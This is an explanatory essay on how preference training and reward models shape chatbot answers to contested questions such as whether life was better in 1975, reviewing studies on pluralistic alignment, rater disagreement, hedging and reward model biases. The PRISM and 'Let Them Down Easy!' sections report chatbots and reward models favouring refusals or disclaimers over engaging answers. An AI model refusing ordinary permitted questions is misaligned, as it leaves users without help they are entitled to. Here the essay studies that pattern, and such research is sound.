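A reward model can retain disagreement between raters by giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained and tested such models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the models the standard behind each rating. Differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% in the two parts, so the method detected that the ratings mixed different standards.

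They then ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. In one version, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 32% to 13%, without making the model less accurate at judging helpfulness. If few raters strongly objected to hedging, the same rule would probably encourage it on an era comparison, even though the method can detect that raters disagree.

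Xiao and colleagues change the optimisation step instead. They argue that even a perfect reward model would not preserve minority views, because the KL penalty carries over the starting model's biases. Their alternative, *preference matching*, replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(R(y)), where R(y) is its reward, and does not depend on the starting model.

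The simplest version made the small model OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, because the bonus rewards variety of any kind and most possible strings of words are meaningless. A revised version applies the bonus only to text that the starting model finds reasonably likely. It scored 1.57 on a measure of mismatch between the chatbot's probabilities and the reward model's, against 2.23 for standard RLHF, on Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 against 1.16 on OPT-1.3B. The revision substantially reduced the mismatch but left much of it, and the test used general assistant conversations rather than contested opinions.

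Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts, one controlling how closely the chatbot follows the starting model and the other how varied its answers are. With two possible answers, the right setting reproduces the raters' split, apart from any bias in the starting model. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method gave more varied replies for a smaller loss of quality than the usual approach of raising the temperature, a setting that makes each word choice more random. But a compromise between standard training and full proportionality gave the best results. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement in preference data is error, which favouring the majority would filter out. The data have no labels showing which disagreements are errors and which are differences in values.

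Another problem with preference matching is that it would not reproduce the 44/24/32 split in first choices on the 1975 question. It would give the probabilities in the β = 1 columns of the table, which are 33/19/49 if hedging comes second and 46/35/19 if it comes last. The method reproduces the probabilities implied by the reward model, which also depend on second and third choices. A developer who wanted the chatbot to match a survey would need to train it on survey answers or adjust its output afterwards.

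*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that combines answers from several demographic perspectives when someone uses the model, without retraining it. The paper reports that 56.8% of its cases from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with national results, have no clear majority. In one such case, no option had more than 30% support, yet a directly prompted model still concentrated on a single option. On average, the method came closer to the survey shares in cases like this.

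### Matching a spread of views or describing it

Rafailov and colleagues raise a strong objection to matching polls at all. They point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The objection also applies to value judgements, though less strongly. A chatbot that matched the Ipsos figures would, at random, tell some users that life was better in 1975 and others that it was worse, without telling either group that people disagree.

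*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates the two aims. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has *Overton pluralism* if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public considers acceptable at a given time. A third aim, *steerable pluralism*, is to answer faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of someone who values safe streets above income.

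Matching a distribution makes sense when a researcher uses a model to simulate respondents or pilot a survey. For a general chatbot, Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution it should match. This matters for the 1975 question because French and Korean respondents answered Ipsos so differently. Even the right national total can hide errors about groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. On the 1975 question, a model could similarly match the public as a whole while attributing the views of the old to the young.

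Describing the range of views avoids the element of chance but requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Both "1975" and "2025" easily meet this standard. The danger is false balance, where a weakly supported view gets the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although language models were poor at this in 2024. A reply that reported the 44/24/32 split and the reasons behind it would give every user information that a poll-matching chatbot conveys only across thousands of conversations.

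How we judge the collapse in the worked example therefore depends on the aim. A chatbot that hedges 98% of the time fails to match the raters' first choices, but it could still describe all their views well. One that says "1975" 94% of the time neither matches their choices nor describes their views well. Ratings may even encourage good descriptions of disagreement if users like them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer replies typically include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes Overton pluralism an explicit goal and trains a single small model to cover multiple viewpoints.

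An answer can include several perspectives and still miss some that people hold, but few studies check for this. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by goal and by whose opinions they used as the reference. They counted some works more than once, which gave 38 entries. Of these, 18 were about matching the shares of opinion, 16 were about following a given perspective, and only four were about covering the range of views.

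Optimisation can also standardise the order in which hedged answers present different views. Slocum and colleagues make the same point about synonyms, noting that a slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate one of two equally good words. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a balanced reply that opens with life expectancy to one that opens with safe streets, and the starting model writes both equally often. Under the formula with β = 0.1, the trained model would write the first version 98% of the time, so nearly all users would read both sides with the case for 2025 first.

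## What human raters reward in answers to contested questions

The worked example depended on how people who favour one era feel about an answer that takes no side. Preference data can help show how they feel, but the available datasets mostly cover other disputes, such as religion, abortion and gun control.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few preference datasets that record who the raters were. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender, but the dataset as a whole skews White, Western and educated. In late 2023, 1,396 of the crowdworkers talked to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations, two each of three types. In *unguided* conversations, participants could raise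 anything. In *values* conversations, they raised something important to them, and in *controversy* conversations, something "where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues deliberately didn't define a good answer. They told the models to write about 50 words, which left little room to present two sides.

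None of the 22 topics assigned to the opening messages is about whether the past was better, although about 30% of the messages didn't fit any topic. The controversy conversations come closest to era comparisons, because in both, people disagree about what makes an answer good.

### Refusals lose points

Kirk and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases and compared scores. After adjusting for length and formatting, they found that answers with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot engage with" scored 9.05 points lower than other answers. Disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" were associated with a further 2.30-point drop. The refusal difference was as large as the effect of removing about 330 characters, roughly the length of a 50-word answer. But all the features together explained less than 6% of the variation in scores.

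In conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose an answer from a model that had not refused 73% of the time. This does not by itself show that they disliked refusals, because a random choice among four answers, one of them a refusal, would avoid the refusal 75% of the time. The figure shows a dislike of refusals only if several models often refused at once.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the PRISM answers with a stricter method. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same message, and allowed for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. Answers with one standard deviation more refusal or disclaimer language scored 2.14 points lower, while answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.05 points, which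 is the difference between answers with a refusal phrase and answers without one.

The penalty also appeared later in the conversations, at 0.81 points, when participants rated pairs of answers from a single model. Participants were therefore not just marking down weak models that often refused.

The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in controversy conversations than in unguided ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Chen and colleagues do not report the penalty for each type separately. If the overall figure is roughly an average weighted by the number of conversations, the penalty was about 2.7 points in unguided conversations and 1.5 in controversy conversations.

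Participants may penalize refusal language less in controversy conversations because they find it more acceptable for a chatbot to hold back on a divisive subject. Another possible explanation is that the phrases mean different things in the two settings. Chen and colleagues' list includes "as an AI" and "I do not have personal opinions", which can introduce a full account of both sides. A reply to the 1975 question that began this way and then compared incomes, health and safety would count as refusal language, although it is a hedged answer. If controversy conversations contained more answers like that, the penalty would be smaller even if participants disliked real refusals just as much.

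### Disagreement over refusals

Averages like these hide differences between raters. Chen and colleagues estimated that the effect of refusal language varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 3.43 points around the average of −2.14. If the effects follow a bell curve, as their statistical model assumes, about 27% of participants gave higher scores to answers with more of this language. The estimate is uncertain because a second method with fewer assumptions could not confirm that people differed at all. The data are also too sparse to identify which participants liked refusals, with a median of six conversations per person.

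*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreement in two datasets where several people judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these cases and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per case.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
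| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Few of the disagreements were about whether a chatbot should refuse. In MultiPref, raters more often disagreed about how it should refuse, for instance whether it should correct the assumption behind a loaded question. The samples were small, so the 4% and 5% figures each represent only a handful of cases.

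One of Zhang and colleagues' examples resembles an era comparison. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Both answers were hedged, and the researchers attributed the raters' disagreement to length. Raters could split in the same way over two hedged answers about 1975, and their choices would then not show whether they wanted a verdict.

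### Personal taste or company rules

A rating can also reflect the reviewer's instructions rather than their own preference. On "culture war" topics, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines asked reviewers to favour answers that describe different viewpoints over answers that side with one. Under a rule like that, a reviewer who thinks life was better in 1975, and would enjoy an answer that said so, should still rank the balanced answer first.

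PRISM avoids this problem by letting participants judge answers by their own standards. So does Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two models' answers. Both groups are still subject to outside influence. For example, 84% of PRISM participants had already used a language model, so existing chatbots may have shaped their idea of a normal answer.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares what raters reward in different datasets. An AI model marked which of two answers showed a trait more strongly, and Cohen's kappa measured how well those marks agreed with the human choices. Kappa is 1 if people always choose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if the trait makes no difference and −1 if they always choose the other answer. For refusing, it was −0.75 in Chatbot Arena, −0.33 in PRISM and +0.18 in MultiPref. When the two answers differed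 on this trait, raters therefore chose the one that refused more in about 12% of cases in Chatbot Arena, 34% in PRISM and 59% in MultiPref.

A chatbot trained on MultiPref would thus learn to treat refusals differently from one trained on Arena votes. Both the instructions to raters and the questions themselves may contribute to this difference. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, and many people would want a chatbot to refuse those even if no instructions told them to favor refusals. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have the same people rate the same answers with and without a written rule.

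Across all kinds of request, Arena voters also showed a modest tendency to choose answers that made more confident statements and to reject answers with an avoidant tone. This does not show that voters want a verdict on contested questions, since a chatbot can confidently explain why people disagree about whether life was better in 1975.

### Ratings without a settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often lack the preferences that the evidence so far assumes they have, particularly when judging values. Most of their support comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers found that respondents often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding an "I don't know" option can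 change results dramatically. John Zaller, also a political scientist, proposed that people hold many conflicting considerations on a political topic and answer from whichever come to mind. Psychologists have found that people often build a preference when asked for one, so describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 cases in which the message, the answer and the model were identical. Among these, one participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral answer 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri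 and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues picked all 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases show what inconsistency looks like but don't show how common it is. They classified 25 as reflecting no real preference, but these were mostly greetings and other exchanges that gave people little to judge. In most cases on value-laden subjects, the researchers concluded that participants had constructed a preference on the spot from considerations they cared about.

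Era comparisons probably belong in that second group. Survey answers shifted with the American presidency and with the list of options, which is some evidence that views of the past are unstable. National totals can hold steady, as Romania's on communism did, even if individuals switch back and forth. But people were not answering at random, since the Ipsos results differed so much by age.

None of these surveys asked the same person the question twice, as a proper test would. Even a person with a firm opinion of 1975 may have no firm opinion about how a chatbot should discuss it. The Kanye West example shows instability in opinions about how a chatbot should answer, which matters more for training because raters judge answers rather than the past itself.

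A chatbot trained on unstable ratings can still strongly favour one kind of answer. Suppose raters prefer a hedged answer to a committed one 70% of the time, but three in ten ratings are effectively coin tosses. The recorded preference falls to 64%. If the two answers start out equally likely, the formula for preference optimisation at β = 0.1 still gives the hedged answer a probability of 99.7%, because optimisation can amplify the preference that remains. Errors that follow a pattern are a greater problem, because the chatbot learns the pattern. For example, if an opening about medicine makes raters think about progress, they may favour answers that praise 2025 even if they didn't hold that view beforehand.

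### Hedging compared with taking a side

PRISM provides little direct evidence on hedging. Chen and colleagues counted phrases common in hedged answers, such as "both sides", "some people believe" and "depends on". Answers with one standard deviation more of these phrases scored 0.65 points higher in the opening exchange, but the difference nearly disappeared in later exchanges. Hedging could still raise scores indirectly, because covering two sides usually takes more words and longer answers scored higher. The gain per standard deviation of length was 1.68 points larger in controversy conversations than in unguided ones.

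In advance, participants rated the importance of summarising multiple viewpoints at 76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the importance of reflecting their own values at 54. Such ratings are an uncertain guide to behaviour. People who gave multiple viewpoints a higher priority did not reward the phrases noticeably more, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as good at covering different views.

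Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much more direct test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, from a set of 20 that included abortion, gun control and taxing the wealthy. For each issue, participants then read one AI answer to a question adapted from Reddit and said how far they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 wrote answers that argued for one side, balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side, and default answers without special instructions.

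| Answer from GPT 5.4 | Approval from people on the conservative side | Approval from people on the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People liked an answer that agreed with them slightly more than a balanced one, and liked both much more than an answer that argued for the other side. On average, people with an opinion therefore liked the balanced answer second best, as in the version of the worked example where the hedged answer dominates. That version needs about 70% of them to have this preference, and the study can't show whether that many do, because each person saw only one answer per issue.

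Some participants disliked balanced answers. Among conservatives, approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Among liberals, it was 14% lower on cutting police funding. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Another praised an answer on gun control for stating its view immediately. Still, balanced answers drew strong disapproval least often, in 4% of ratings, compared with 14% for one-sided answers.

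These results may not apply to the 1975 question, mainly because the subject and the setting differ. Views on abortion are probably tied more closely to moral and party identity than most people's views of 1975 are, so people may enjoy agreement less and mind disagreement less when the question is about eras. Participants also stated their own position just before reading, which may have made them more alert to which side the answer took. They were also judging replies to someone else's question, and people who have asked a chatbot themselves whether life was better in 1975 may be less patient with "it depends".

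Stray and colleagues did not test refusals, so ranking them against balanced and one-sided answers means combining studies. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where raters followed their own taste, refusals did worse than other answers. Among answers that engage with a contested question, a balanced one gets the highest average approval unless more than about 78% of raters share a one-sided answer's view, a threshold calculated from the figures in the table. Human ratings therefore probably push chatbots away from refusing and towards hedging on most era comparisons, even without a company rule in favour of neutrality.

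Whether raters prefer hedging could depend on who is in the rating pool. Of the Ipsos respondents who chose a year, 65% chose 1975, well short of the 78% needed for raters to favour a one-sided answer if approval worked as it did for American policy issues. The figure was 80% in France and 83% among Baby Boomers across all 30 countries. On the same assumption, raters drawn only from French people with a preference would slightly favour a chatbot that said life was better in 1975. Including the 29% of French respondents who chose neither year would probably make the pool favour hedging again.

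## What reward models score highly when tested directly

In RLHF, a chatbot learns from the reward model's scores, not from the raters themselves. If raters preferred hedged answers but the reward model scored definite ones higher, the chatbot would learn to give definite answers. Researchers can look for such gaps by giving a reward model a question with each possible answer and comparing the scores. Because a reward model scores any answer it is given, this avoids a common problem in testing chatbots, which may refuse a survey question or give an answer that isn't one of the options.

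### Turning scores into shares

Elle used this method on multiple-choice survey questions. The reward model received the question, the numbered list of options and one of the options as the answer, and Elle repeated this for every option. A formula called softmax then turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of option A = exp(R(A)) / (sum of exp(R) over all the options).

Preference optimisation at β = 1 would produce these same probabilities if the starting model were equally likely to give each option.

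Suppose a reward model scores the answers to the Ipsos question at 0.6 for "1975", 0.3 for "neither" and 0 for "2025". These scores convert to shares of 44%, 32% and 24%, the same as in the survey. But reward models score on different scales, and the scale changes the result. The table shows the shares if every score is ten times smaller or larger. The last column gives one of Elle's measures of agreement, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the survey's, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

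| Scores for "1975", "neither" and "2025" | Shares | Agreement with the Ipsos result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 34%, 33%, 32% | 0.91 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 44%, 32%, 24% | over 0.99 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95%, 5%, 0.2% | 0.49 |

Every row ranks the options in the same order as the public does. Yet a reward model that barely distinguishes between them gets 0.91, and one that strongly favours the public's most common answer gets 0.49. Real reward models differ in scale by at least this much. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers with ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, and the variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12.

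Both the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them matter, because a wider gap has a stronger effect on training unless the developer adjusts β to compensate. Elle argues instead that only the order matters, because two reward models that rank answers identically would train a chatbot the same way.

### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. Their agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model built on Pythia, a family of open language models. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because weak preferences can produce a high number as easily as shared opinions can.

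Elle also used 493 questions from Pew's American surveys and ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely each reward model's shares matched theirs. The options for these questions have a natural order, and Elle measured the match with the Wasserstein distance. The seven rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.30). Overall, the scores came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with strong ideological views ranked low.

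The reward models may have learned opinions that are more common in the groups that ranked well. Or the models' shares may have been spread fairly evenly across the options, which would place them closest to any group whose members disagree with one another a lot. People with strong ideological views tend to agree among themselves, so an even spread would match their answers badly. Comparing the groups with a reward model that scores every option equally would help separate the two explanations.

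The results also do not isolate the effect of human ratings, because at least two of the seven models, Starling and UltraRM, learned partly from an AI judge's preferences. Nor do the scores show how the models would rate a refusal, because Elle removed the "Refused" option before scoring.

Elle tried to shift the scores towards particular groups by adding a description to the prompt, such as telling the model to answer as a woman or as someone with a low income. The descriptions had small effects, and the scores matched most groups better without them. A user who tells a chatbot "I'm 70 and I live in France" before asking about 1975 might expect the answer to reflect those details. If reward models respond to such details as weakly as the tested models responded to the descriptions, preference optimisation would do little to train the chatbot to use them.

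### Why another test found a left-leaning bias

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly different conclusion. Three open reward models all gave left-leaning political statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. The statements came from 13,855 pairs written by GPT-3.5, with both sides of each pair addressing the same topic. One pair, quoted in MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, contrasts "The government should heavily subsidize health care" with a statement that private markets are the best way to keep health care affordable.

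To test whether raters' opinions were responsible for the left-leaning bias, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four sets of these statements, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning political statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones.

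Fulay and colleagues had already removed the few political items from the training data. They also checked whether wording could explain the result, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that only counted short runs of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets. They left the cause open, but since these reward models were trained without any human preference data, human ratings cannot be the only source of such a lean.

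Elle's results and those of Fulay and colleagues can both be right. Both teams tested UltraRM-13b, and Elle's rankings were similar across models, so the choice of models is probably not the main reason the results differ. The questions differed more. Fulay and colleagues used only partisan statements, whereas the Pew questions Elle used also cover subjects such as personal relationships and whether robots will take people's jobs. A reward model could match the opinions of less educated Southerners on those subjects and still give higher scores to left-leaning statements about health care.

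The measures also differ. If a reward model scored the left-leaning option 0.1 higher on every political question, Fulay and colleagues would record a consistent left-leaning bias. Elle's method would turn the same scores into shares of 52.5% and 47.5%, closer to the answers of an evenly divided group than to those of committed liberals.

A left-leaning reward model would not necessarily favour 2025 over 1975. The left lean was strong on climate change and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. A reward model with this pattern might favour 1975 for its stronger unions or 2025 for its cleaner energy. Party affiliation doesn't consistently predict which era Americans prefer either, because Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on the 50-year question when the presidency changed hands.

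### Scoring every one-word answer

Survey options and paired statements show only how a reward model scores the answers that a researcher thought of. Christian and colleagues avoided this limitation by having each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes as single units. The ten models came from near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Those built on Meta's Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had 256,000.

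They then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". With "best", in nine of the ten models, the same difference in positivity between two words changed the score more when both words were positive than when both were negative. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models individually.

Christian and colleagues compare this to a known effect in people, who pay more attention to the attractions of two holidays when asked which to take, and to the drawbacks when asked which to cancel. Wording might affect scores in a similar way for "Was life better in 1975?" and "Was life worse in 1975?", even though both questions involve the same comparison. The first might favour answers that dwell on an era's benefits, and the second answers about its hardships. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used superlatives and one-word replies.

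Some replies scored well on both the "best" and the "worst" questions, including non-committal words such as "depends" and "impossible", which Christian and colleagues class as refusals. They also used a search algorithm to find replies of several words that one Gemma-based model scored highly. Answers that stressed how subjective the question was did well, especially for "worst". This fits the idea that reward models score hedging highly on questions with no agreed standard.

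But "depends" was not among the 20 highest-scoring tokens for the "greatest" question in either that Gemma-based model or a Llama-based model from the same developer. The Gemma-based model's top 20 included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the Llama-based model's included "freedom" and "opportunity". The question asked for one word, so committed replies may have scored higher because they followed the instruction better.

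The team also compared the scores with human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, and some of the largest differences were for things that might come up in a comparison of eras. Visitors ranked technology about 48th out of more than 7,000 items and computers about 96th, while the reward models ranked them about 634th and 1,353rd on average. The models gave their highest scores to ideas such as unconditional love and imagination. The site's visitors may like technology more than most people do, so the public's ranking could be closer to the models' than these figures suggest.

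### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score, so it starts with associations from that model's original training text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, examines whether these associations survive training on preference data. It uses ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the "greatest" and "worst" questions to compare the scores of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", and with *communion*, such as "love" and "family".

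On the positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The difference was moderate. The original Llama and Gemma models, before any training as assistants, showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words.

Reward models from different developers also differ in their preference data, so the researchers trained their own with identical data and settings, varying only the language model they started from. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank substantially only with about 100,000 or more.

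The researchers added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion words even more than the Gemma version did. Its gap with the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. An existing pair of reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

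People often compare eras by standards close to agency and communion, such as freedom in the Romanian surveys. A reward model that scores freedom highly could favour answers that begin with political rights, and one that scores communion highly could favour answers about families and neighbours. Christian and colleagues tested single words rather than full answers, so this effect is only a possibility.

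Their findings also make it harder to tell what ratings cause. Suppose a company replaced its Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one trained on the same human choices, and the chatbot began to lead with freedom instead of family life. The change would come from preference optimisation, but no rater would have asked for it. In a before-and-after test of the chatbot, it would still look like an effect of ratings. Inherited associations might also explain why Fulay and colleagues found a political lean in reward models trained only on facts, though the agency and communion experiments did not test political statements.

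### Scores for different ways of refusing

PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers with refusal language, so a reward model that learned from similar people should do so too. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared users' reactions with reward models' scores for five ways of responding to a request that might be harmful:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
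- a redirection to a safer topic
- *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses
- full compliance.

In one study, 480 people in the United States rated eight replies each. Before reading a reply, participants read a supposed motive for their request, which was sometimes innocent and sometimes malicious. They liked full compliance best whatever the motive. Partial compliance came second, and it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal.

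The researchers then scored the five kinds of reply with five trained reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Of the four alternatives to full compliance, users liked partial compliance best, but it often received the lowest scores. Several models gave direct refusals their highest scores when the prompt included a malicious reason.

Part of this mismatch may be intentional. The participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone who wanted to cause harm, and a developer has good reason not to reward that. The reward models gave their highest scores to full or partial compliance when a request sounded harmless, but to direct and explained refusals once the researchers added a malicious reason.

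A question about life in 1975 resembles the harmless requests more than the malicious ones. If the same pattern held, reward models would score an answer that engaged with the question higher than a refusal, which would match the human ratings in PRISM. But Zheng and colleagues chose requests that raised concerns about offensive language, dangerous subjects, false information or privacy, and a reward model may treat disputed opinions differently.

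Their results are even less informative about hedged answers. Partial compliance is deliberately vague, whereas a hedged answer can give exact figures for incomes and crime without saying which era was better. A low score for vagueness would not apply to that kind of answer.

Reward models also differ in how they score answers that withhold judgement. In Elle's stereotype test, Beaver never gave the highest score to the option "Unknown", even when it was correct because the question lacked the necessary information. The two Pythia-based models tended to score that option highest, even when the question included enough information to answer it. If these patterns extended to era comparisons, a chatbot trained with Beaver could decline to judge less often than one trained with a Pythia-based model, even if their developers wanted the same behaviour.

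### From short options to written answers

None of these studies reports how a reward model scores answers about whether one era was better than another. Some of Elle's 493 Pew questions may ask about the past, but the published results combine all the questions. The evidence therefore comes from tests on related subjects, and most of those tests used answers much shorter than a chatbot would write.

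Length matters because a reward model scores whole answers, so its scores for short options may not predict what the trained chatbot will write. Suppose it gives the bare option "1975" a score of 0.5 and "2025" a score of 0.2. On a test with listed options, it would appear to favour 1975. The same reward model might give a full paragraph in favour of 1975 a score of 1.0, a paragraph in favour of 2025 a score of 1.2, and a balanced paragraph 2.0. If the starting model were equally likely to write each paragraph, the trained chatbot would hedge more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. When it did take a side, it would usually choose 2025.

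A high score also matters little if the chatbot would never write the answer. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find longer replies that scored highly, and many of these were ungrammatical.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to real use by scoring full replies. They matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey with questions that PRISM participants had asked. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two replies that implied opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles. The team tested two trained reward models and four chatbots used as judges.

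When given no information about the user, all six reward models favoured replies that placed less importance on God, national pride and respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. A reward model with these leanings might give a lower score to an answer that compared the two eras by churchgoing or patriotism, even if the answer didn't say which era was better.

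Style had a large effect too. Most of the six models favoured longer replies and more difficult language, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. In another test, the researchers described a user's values and preferred style, then offered one reply that matched only the values and another that matched only the style. The models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. A long, formal, balanced account of both eras could therefore score well mainly because of its length and formality.

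Even with full replies, the result can depend on how researchers phrase the prompt. Elle varied the format of one survey question and found no significant change in how the reward models ranked the options. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found a much larger effect on a test of everyday moral judgement. One reward model scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of pairs when the prompt was a fixed general question, but in 99.6% when the prompt stated the task explicitly. Tested only with the first prompt, the model would have seemed poor at moral judgement, although the main problem was the prompt.

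Averages can also hide a reward model's biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models gave higher scores to statements that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to statements that repeated stereotypes about gender and occupation. Together, the two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so the models looked neutral. A reward model could also look neutral across a set of era comparisons if it favoured the past on street safety and the present on medicine.

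## The same model before and after preference training

A reward model's scores show which answers training would encourage, but not whether the chatbot's answers change. To find out, researchers can ask the same questions of *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Two checkpoints share the same design and pretraining text, so apart from chance, any difference between their answers comes from the training between them. Comparing chatbots from two companies can't isolate a cause this way, because those chatbots differ in many ways at once.

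Comparing only a base model with its finished version combines the effects of SFT and preference optimisation, which can be opposite. Suppose SFT raises the share of neutral answers by 40 percentage points and preference optimisation then lowers it by 15. A researcher with only the first and last checkpoints would see a rise of 25 points, and might conclude that preference optimisation increased neutrality when it reduced it. A checkpoint saved between the two stages would let the researcher see the 15-point drop.

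### Neutrality learned from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout both stages. They trained the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They made test questions by rephrasing messages that PRISM participants had sent to chatbots, then sorted the questions by subject and used GPT-4o to remove purely factual ones. The final set had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 subjects. The subjects include immigration, abortion, the death penalty and family values, but none is historical.

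Each checkpoint wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend on which model classified the answers.

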